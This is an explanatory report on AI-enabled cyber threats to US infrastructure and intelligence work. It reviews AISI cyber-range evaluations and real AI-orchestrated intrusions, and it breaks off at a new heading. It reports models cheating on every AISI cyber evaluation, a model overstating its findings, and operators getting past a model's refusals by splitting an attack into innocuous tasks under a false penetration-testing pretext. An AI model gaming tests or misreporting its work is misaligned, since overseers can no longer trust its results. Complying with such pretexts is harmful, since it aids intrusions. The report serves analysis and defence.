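# Why the United States may be unprepared for AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure and intelligence tradecraft

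## The claim that the United States is unprepared, and the terms it uses

Some American analysts, officials and former officials argue that the United States is unprepared for what its adversaries can do with artificial intelligence in two fields. One is critical infrastructure, the water, power, health and communications systems that the country cannot do without for long. The other is intelligence tradecraft, the methods intelligence officers use to meet the people who give them secrets, communicate with them and avoid detection. The effort needed to defeat either one used to protect it. Breaking into a power company's control system took a skilled team, and following an intelligence officer around a city took several teams and their cars. These analysts and officials argue that AI has reduced the effort needed for both, while American institutions still plan as if it had not.

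Few people make the whole case at once. Pieced together from its different versions, it has five steps:

1. AI makes attacks cheaper. Work that once needed specialists and long study now needs fewer people and less time.
2. American infrastructure is exposed. Many utilities run equipment that outsiders can reach over a network and that the owners find hard to update.
3. AI makes covert identities harder to keep. Software can search camera footage, phone records and travel data for the pattern that gives an intelligence officer away.
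4. American institutions respond too slowly. Budgets, rules and repairs take months or years.
5. The country should therefore invest in defence, such as finding and fixing weak points, and in offence, such as disrupting attackers and using AI in its own spying.

All but the last are claims of fact that evidence can support or undermine, though judging "too slowly" also requires a standard. The last is a policy recommendation, which does not follow from the facts alone. Someone could accept that attacks have become cheaper and still think spare pumps and better passwords would do more good than AI tools. The case for offence also depends on a premise found nowhere else in the list, that striking back, or threatening to, makes attacks on American utilities less likely.

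The argument also makes two separate claims, one about critical infrastructure and one about foreign surveillance of intelligence officers. Evidence about one has very little bearing on the other. If the surveillance claim turned out to be wrong, for example, water plants would be no safer.

### What counts as critical infrastructure, and who owns it

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would badly damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts them into 16 sectors, including water, energy, health care and communications. The definition can be applied loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included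 petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list of priority assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them ranked as especially critical. A warning that "infrastructure" is vulnerable may therefore concern anything from a nuclear plant to a small town's well.

Private companies own much of U.S. critical infrastructure. The National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that coordinates the defence of these networks, as putting the private share of energy infrastructure above 80 percent. The water sector has a different problem, its large number of small operators. Noyes (2026), in *America’s Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*, counts roughly 50,000 small water systems, most of them without dedicated IT staff.

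Washington therefore has to persuade more often than it can command. Andrew Faulhaber points out in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* that, apart from a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers, nothing obliges private owners to cooperate with the government. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

### Office computers, industrial computers and AI agents

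A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel records, while operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. An IT failure deprives a company of data or the use of it, whereas an OT failure may stop the water supply. OT is also harder to maintain, because a plant cannot halt its pumps whenever a supplier issues a security update.

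Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, do much of the work in OT. A PLC is a small industrial computer that switches equipment on and off according to sensor readings. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the depth of the water. The utility's engineers have loaded the PLC with a short program that holds two limits, say three metres and five metres. If the depth falls below three metres, the program starts the pump. If it rises above five, the program stops the pump. Anywhere in between, the pump stays as it was. The program repeats this check many times a minute, for years. Staff can watch the level on a screen and change the two limits, sometimes from the other side of town.

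That convenience is also the weakness, because an intruder who reaches the controller over a network may be able to do whatever the staff can do. But someone can often still walk to the pump and work it by hand.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and stops. An agent told to find out-of-date software on a company's network would run a scanning program, read the output and choose its next action, continuing until it had finished or run out of options. The person in charge sets the goal and leaves most of the steps to the agent, which saves labour but reduces that person's control. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and of the military's Cyber Command, suggested in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a state that had hacked systems supporting another country's food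 or water supply could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an agent.

### Case officers, sources and cover

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is intelligence that comes from people rather than from intercepted signals or satellite pictures. A case officer is the intelligence officer who recruits and manages those people. A source is a person, such as a defence ministry official, who secretly passes information to a case officer. Intelligence officers call a source an "agent" or "asset", but "agent" can now be confused with "AI agent".

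An intelligence officer and a source need each other but must not be seen together. The source has access to secrets but no safe way to send them out. The officer has money, training and a link to headquarters, but is the sort of person a security service wants to follow. Officers therefore work under cover, a false identity or job that hides their intelligence work and gives them an ordinary reason to live in the city and talk to strangers. Official cover is a government post, typically at an embassy, and usually brings diplomatic protection from prosecution. Non-official cover, such as a job in a private business, brings no such protection but places the officer among a much larger crowd of foreigners.

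When cover fails, the source tends to suffer more than the officer, who may only face expulsion. A security service that has identified one case officer can also look for people that officer has met. The claim about covert identities therefore concerns the safety of sources as well as officers, and also recruitment, because a country whose officers cannot keep their cover will struggle to recruit sources.

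### Three meanings of "prepared"

People who disagree about whether the United States is prepared sometimes mean different things by "prepared." It can mean being able to prevent an attack, by keeping intruders out or stopping them before they do harm. It can also mean being able to detect an attack, including one that has not yet caused damage, or being able to keep services running during an attack and recover quickly afterwards.

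The Congressional Research Service traces a similar division in federal policy, between protection and resilience. Protection means identifying the most important assets and hardening them. Resilience means using spare capacity, contingency plans and training to keep the function going when some assets fail, so that no single asset matters so much. Policy leaned towards protection in the early period after the attacks of September 2001 and has since moved towards resilience.

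Noticing an attack is a separate part of preparedness because some attackers stay hidden for a long time before they do any damage. Jones's 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, *25 Years After 9/11*, describes the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon, which got into American power, water, communications and transport systems so that it could sabotage them in a crisis. Gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later is called pre-positioning. Until the attacker uses that access, there is no outage to recover from and no alarm from the plant floor. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and calls for new mechanisms to detect, investigate and learn from attacks that use it.

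A country can fail at prevention and still do well at recovery, as Poland showed at the end of 2025. On 29 December, in snow and freezing weather, attackers struck several energy sites at once, aiming to destroy rather than to steal or demand ransom. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the first account from the national computer emergency team, covers more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged control equipment at the farms, and the grid operator lost remote control of the stations, though the farms kept generating power. At the large plant, the intruders had been in the network for a long time and had gained powerful accounts, but security software blocked their data-destroying program when they tried to run it.

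The attackers did disrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they reached its OT network and shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and no customer lost heat. Investigators took more than three months to find that the attackers had got in through a private mobile-data network, a route CERT Polska had never before seen attackers use.

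The smaller plant did not prevent the attack, but it recovered. Staff responded promptly when the turbine stopped, though the attackers' path to it went undetected for months. In January 2026 the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) announced that the country had successfully defended itself. The heat stayed on, but the defense did not keep a hostile group from reaching a turbine and stopping it.

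American writing on the subject has the same ambiguity. Noyes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, puts "We Are Not Ready" in his title, but his benchmark for the country is the town of Braham, Minnesota, whose crews had their water plant running again about 90 minutes after one of the July 2026 attacks on water systems. He wants larger water systems to prove every year that they can run by hand for 72 hours. He is mostly concerned with recovery and how much it currently depends on local improvisation.

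### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Faulhaber, at CSIS, imagines a cyberattack in 2030 that takes down power, banks and phones at once. He asks how the country could survive the first days, and his proposals include a clearer federal command for such emergencies. His colleague Seth Jones told Congress that American intelligence efforts are "far too siloed, under-resourced, and unprepared" for threats from hostile states. Jones's evidence includes missiles, drones and sabotage as well as hacking, so his verdict is only partly about AI. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund the security of local utilities, small businesses and open-source software.

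In *Scaling Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Nguyen argues that American cybersecurity rested for thirty years on unwritten assumptions, including that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive. He wants agencies and company boards to write down the assumptions their security depends on and check whether they still hold. He thinks new mandates or regulators would miss the problem.

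The bluntest statement about spying dates from soon after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when Brian Drake, a former director of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* that the United States was "woefully unprepared". Drake held that American failure to counter AI surveillance in China and Russia had in effect ruled out human intelligence work there. He supported this with figures for cameras and facial recognition, but cited no cases of officers caught. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, complains in the testimony *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* of "Sputnik warnings without a Sputnik response", meaning that Washington keeps recognising the Chinese threat but does too little about it. The main proposal for investment in American spying itself is *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), in which the Special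 Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group, sets out how AI could assist case officers.

Former officials tend to stress infrastructure. Route Fifty's *‘I do not have confidence’ that US infrastructure is cyber-secure* (2025) reports that Anne Neuberger, the senior White House cyber official under President Biden, said she had no confidence that any part of it was safe. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, told Axios that he worries about AI helping adversaries to cut the power and perhaps disable the backups. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that former officials and industry leaders fear that a shrunken CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can no longer get utilities and banks ready.

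Serving officials have conceded some of this. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said in August that government and business had historically been reactive about network security, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026). Charles Marino makes a looser form of the argument in television commentary. EconoTimes' *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness* (2026) reports that he says the country is playing catch-up and advises families to store one to two weeks of supplies.

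The administration rejects the charge of inaction. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released in late November, describes a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems. Nakasone questions whether vulnerability leads to attack. He says states know that attacking the United States directly is risky because it would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. His argument applies to deliberate attacks by governments and is less reassuring about criminals or the kind of accidents he also describes.

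The main dissent on intelligence comes from Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer. He agrees that AI will make surveillance far harder to escape, but he expects human sources to become more valuable as AI floods electronic channels with fakes. He makes this case in Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, and more briefly in The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World*.

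The most common objection on the infrastructure side, made by security specialists, is that AI only speeds up attacks defenders already know. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that they think AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break into utilities, and notes that the summer's attacks caused only limited disruption. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told her that the old problems remain, including exposed OT and systems that nobody can simply switch off. These specialists do not dispute that attacks have become easier. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another security firm, said that attackers might once have had to obtain a PLC or study its manuals before targeting it, and Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that AI is lowering the time, cost and expertise it takes to exploit existing weaknesses.

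## How AI lowers the cost of a cyber intrusion

Breaking into a network is mostly patient work. An attacker reads documentation, tries something, notes why it failed and tries something else. Until recently, this took a skilled person, whose time was the main expense. If an AI agent can do much of the work instead, attacks can become more common without becoming more sophisticated. Researchers have tried to measure how much cheaper AI makes an attack, though mostly on simulated networks.

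### The stages of an intrusion

A full intrusion can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models. The work falls roughly into four stages: finding a target, getting in, moving through the network and reaching the goal.

To find a way into a regional power company, an attacker has to learn which of its machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, who works there and which suppliers can log in remotely. Most of this information is public but scattered across websites, job adverts and technical records. A person might need days to piece it together for one company, while an AI agent can gather and summarise it for many companies with little help. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, reviews the public evidence and warns that a small firm no longer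 has to be valuable in itself to become a target, because an automated campaign can attack it along with many others.

Intruders usually get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Tricking an employee into giving up a password used to take someone fluent in the language and familiar with how the company writes, but a language model can now draft a plausible message for each recipient. When a supplier learns of a flaw, it typically issues an update and publishes a description of the problem, and attackers race to exploit the flaw on machines whose owners have not yet updated them. Turning the description into a working attack used to take a programmer. Koch cites an experiment in which an AI agent given the published descriptions exploited a substantial part of a small set of real flaws, while the other models and the scanning programs tested failed.

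The first machine an intruder reaches, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, is rarely the target. From there the intruder has to find out what else is on the network, gain administrator privileges and move from machine to machine, often backing out of dead ends. This stage used to require the most expertise, because networks differ too much for one script to work on all of them. An AI agent can read the result of each attempt and choose the next one.

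Public knowledge also helps attackers, because once a capable person publishes a way to exploit a flaw, less capable people can use it. Koch's main example is Copy Fail, a flaw that came to light in 2026 in Linux, the operating system on many servers. It can't be used to break in from outside, but someone who already has an ordinary account on a vulnerable machine can use it to take full control.

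The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. A thief has to find the few valuable documents among thousands, and an agent can read and sort them. An extortionist has to find and lock the files the company cannot work without. Someone who wants to stop a turbine has to understand the physical process as well as the computers, which is harder.

So far, criminals have used AI more in some of these stages than in others. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3 percent used AI to write malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used it to help move through a network they had already entered. The figures cover only one company's models and the users it caught.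 They also end just before April 2026, when a model first completed a long simulated intrusion from start to finish.

### Less skill, more speed, more targets

When attacks require less skill, more people can carry them out. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the clearest evidence that AI reduces the skill required, a comparison by the research institute RAND. In an earlier RAND study, people attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some background in security.

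The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models act as agents on a computer. They used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most of the change seems to come from the agent carrying out steps and working out why any failed, which a novice with a chatbot still had to do. The challenges had no defenders, though, and each tested a narrow skill, so they show that a beginner can now complete individual steps, but not that a beginner can run a whole operation.

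When attackers work faster, defenders have less time to fix flaws. Suppose a utility installs security updates every 30 days, and attackers need three weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. In the worst case, the utility is exposed for nine days. If attackers need only one day, that rises to 29. Owners of OT may wait months for a chance to halt the plant and update it, so faster attackers make this long-standing weakness much more dangerous.

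AI agents can let an attacker reach more targets even if they are neither better nor faster than people. A team of five can work inside only a few networks at a time, whereas an attacker can run as many copies of an agent as the budget allows. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model continue an intrusion that a different model had begun, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after one intruder may therefore be cheap for the next to break into.

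Koch expects sellers to package the capability as a service that adapts known attacks and guides buyers through the steps, rather than every small criminal becoming an expert hacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, judged in 2025 that the spread of AI tools was highly likely to give more states and non-state actors the means to break into networks. Some of that has happened. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency now sees real attackers using agentic attack frameworks, software that lets AI agents plan and run the steps of an intrusion, but it says these tools exploit no new kinds of weakness.

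### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the average return per attempt.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to attack one company, at $100 an hour, so the cost c is $4,000. An AI agent with brief human supervision makes the same attempt for $400. A success is worth $100,000 in either case, but the agent succeeds half as often.

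| | Expert by hand | Agent with brief supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target (c) | $4,000 | $400 |
| Chance of success (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average return (p × V) | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average gain or loss | −$3,000 | +$100 |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 4% | 0.4% |

The agent fails 199 times out of 200, but each attempt costs so little that the attacker still makes an average profit of $100. That is hardly worth the trouble for a single attempt, but an attacker who tries 1,000 companies spends $400,000 and can expect about five successes worth $500,000 in total, for a profit of $100,000. Doing the same by hand would take 40,000 hours, about twenty years of full-time work for one person.

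The condition also determines who becomes a target. With a 1 percent chance of success, the expert should ignore any company worth less than $400,000 to an attacker. With a 0.5 percent chance, the agent's threshold is $80,000. Companies between those thresholds used to be safe because they were not worth the expert's effort. Many small utilities and clinics may be in this group, although nobody has published reliable values of V for them.

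Defenders can make an attack unprofitable without making the company impregnable. If better passwords and prompt updates cut the agent's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, the average return falls to $250 and the attack loses money again. But if the agent's cost later falls to $100, the attack becomes profitable once more, so defenses need to keep improving as agents get cheaper.

The cost in the formula should also include the risk of arrest, the expense of laundering a ransom and the price of any access the attacker buys from someone else, none of which an agent reduces much. If thousands of criminals attack at once, companies may also start to refuse ransoms, which would lower V. The formula fits criminals better than governments, because a state that wants hidden access to a power grid does not measure V in dollars and could always afford $4,000. Cheap agents would matter to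 a state mainly because they would let its few skilled people cover more targets.

### What the simulated networks measured

The best public measurements of c and p come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges and moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why. A capture-the-flag system is usually a handful of machines that can all reach each other, with few false trails, and a program checks only whether the player found the hidden text. An attacker on a real network has to explore, remember what one machine revealed about another and return to it later. Much of that work is dull, so it shows where a machine might replace a person.

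AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated cyberattack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the office-IT part. The test therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial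 equipment, and AISI warned against treating the failure as evidence of weakness in that area.

The following month, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a rate of three in ten on a weakly defended network is still far above the half a percent in the illustration.

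An attacker can get further with a model by spending more money, without acquiring any more skill. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text roughly the size of a short word, and AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. The average number of completed steps kept rising as models used more tokens, up to that limit, and AISI expects it would have continued to rise beyond it.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, while the expert's 20 hours would cost $2,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. This comparison makes AI look cheaper than it is, because Opus 4.6 got only halfway on average and the $85 excludes any time a person might spend supervising it. The most expensive model is not always the best value. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear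 all cyberattack simulations* describes tests in which the security firm XBOW found that an agent running on GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

AISI also tracks progress with a measure it calls a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI estimates for a large set of narrow hacking tasks, with real timings for over a third of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

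In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data on general software tasks from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, and a separate analysis, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months for hacking tasks.

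Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up for good, partly because of limits in its tests. AISI caps each task at a modest 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how today's models would handle a week-long task, and data on human completion times is sparsest for the longest tasks, where it matters most.

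Cheating also makes the scores uncertain. In July 2026 AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes a test by taking a shortcut has not necessarily shown an ability it could use elsewhere.

### Which limits later tests have removed

The ranges of early 2026 were easy targets. The networks were small and weakly defended, AISI had planted a route through them, and the model began with access. Nobody was monitoring them, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once inside, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

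Newer models made the old ranges less informative. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI staff had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route through it, so a model has to find its own.

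AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

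The result removes the objection that the route was planted and much of the objection that the target was weakly defended. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later, so the result cannot yet be used to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

Zero Energy does not establish whether models can break in from outside, because a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but in effect began with a foothold inside. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

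Evidence about how attackers first get into a system has to come from other sources. Ghanem said in his 2025 talk that AISI had cut back on trials of phishing emails because other research had already established that risk well enough. For software flaws, the most useful test is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, conducted with OpenAI. It gave models 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several flaws unknown to the suppliers, including one in a widely used database system that could be exploited over a network. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

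Models have also done well on at least one real network, AISI's own research platform. AISI's engineers set several models to look for weaknesses in it. One used less than £150 in tokens to find a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. According to AISI, the engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but a routine review would probably have missed it. The model had permission, and no one was trying to stop it during the test.

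That last condition has held in every test so far. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team monitoring the network and responding. Like the older ranges, it was smaller than most company networks, and it had no cloud systems or real users. Ghanem said the first thing he would want to check is probably whether an agent can avoid a monitoring system. One reason for this gap in testing is that the people who could build a realistically defended range are busy defending real networks.

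The limited evidence on evasion suggests slower progress. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 percent on evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while the average on long, multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent. An intruder that a security team detects and removes on the first day has a low probability of success, however cheap the attempt was.

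This is less reassuring for small water systems than for large banks. Large banks employ people to watch their networks around the clock, but few small water systems have anyone to do that, so a test range with nobody watching is fairly realistic for those systems.

AISI also ran the OpenAI models on Zero Energy without the safeguards that limit help with hacking, and says the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept the more permissive version for approved security users. An ordinary criminal would have to get around those safeguards or use another tool.

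Attackers can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run privately, beyond the developer's control. AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The same 100-million-token attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

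If that gap had held, open models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In a joint assessment in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

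## What recorded attacks show about AI in attackers' hands

Tests on simulated networks show what models can do when nobody is trying to stop them. Since late 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have also published accounts of real attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. The first group of attackers used Anthropic's model, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell security products, so all three companies have a commercial interest in how serious the attacks look. But they also hold records that outsiders lack.

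### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its agent software, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The roughly 30 organisations the group attacked, in several countries, included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

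The group wrote its own software to manage the attack. An operator entered a target, and the software split the work into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave each one to a copy of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told it they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. It also kept notes detailed enough for another operator to take over.

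Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in the intrusions. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise twenty or more intrusions at once.

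The results were modest for that much activity. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The model often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore includes some worthless work. Anthropic also inferred the human share from the speed and volume of requests to Claude, and could not see any work the operators did elsewhere.

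The attackers used little custom malware. They relied mostly on free, standard security tools and focused their own engineering on connecting those tools to the model. Anthropic concluded that groups with less money and experience might now be able to mount attacks on this scale.

### ARTEX and its spread

The 2025 group had to build its attack software, but in July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released a ready-made equivalent, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could download it. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows testers to attack its network so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, planning agents break it into steps, and worker agents carry out the steps, against many targets at once if the user wishes. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with whichever one the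 user connects.

Hackers soon misused it, beginning malicious campaigns by August at the latest, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In South Korea, financially motivated attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

On 8 October the developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that other journalists had identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. In a statement on GitHub, the developer wrote that ARTEX was for learning and research, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and promised not to release any more public versions.

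By then other people had copies. The FBI found ARTEX still circulating in archived and modified versions, and in a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of the panels, so the total is not a count of attackers. It does show that removing the original did not stop the spread, though nobody can know how fast ARTEX would have spread if it had stayed on GitHub.

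ARTEX also weakened one of the defences that had worked in 2025. Anthropic could detect the earlier campaign and close the attackers' accounts because they were its customers. The FBI found that the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations it examined mostly used Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. It attributed this partly to price and partly to the models' lack of visible safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no supplier can detect the misuse.

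### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

On 21 October Microsoft linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, a hacking group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their IT.

The group first tried to guess passwords and failed. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations in the four days ending 14 October, with a peak of 2,900 failures a minute (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Nearly 98 percent of the responses were lockouts, which account systems trigger automatically after too many wrong guesses.

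The next day the group turned to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which has access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts so that it can back up their data. With stolen Cloud Backup credentials, the attackers could sign in as a trusted application without guessing anyone's password. Their agents tried more than 2,250 tenants, which are individual organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. In some, the agents studied the organisation's directory, added credentials that would let them return, and changed user groups and administrator roles. ConnectWise shut the service down on 17 October and began restoring it four days later.

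Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Microsoft wrote that most of the targeting failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases it gained that access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Microsoft did not say how many ConnectWise customers the group compromised, and cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data. The figure of 2,250 is a count of attempts, so the number of victims could be far smaller.

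### Vapor Panda and the value of nine in 200

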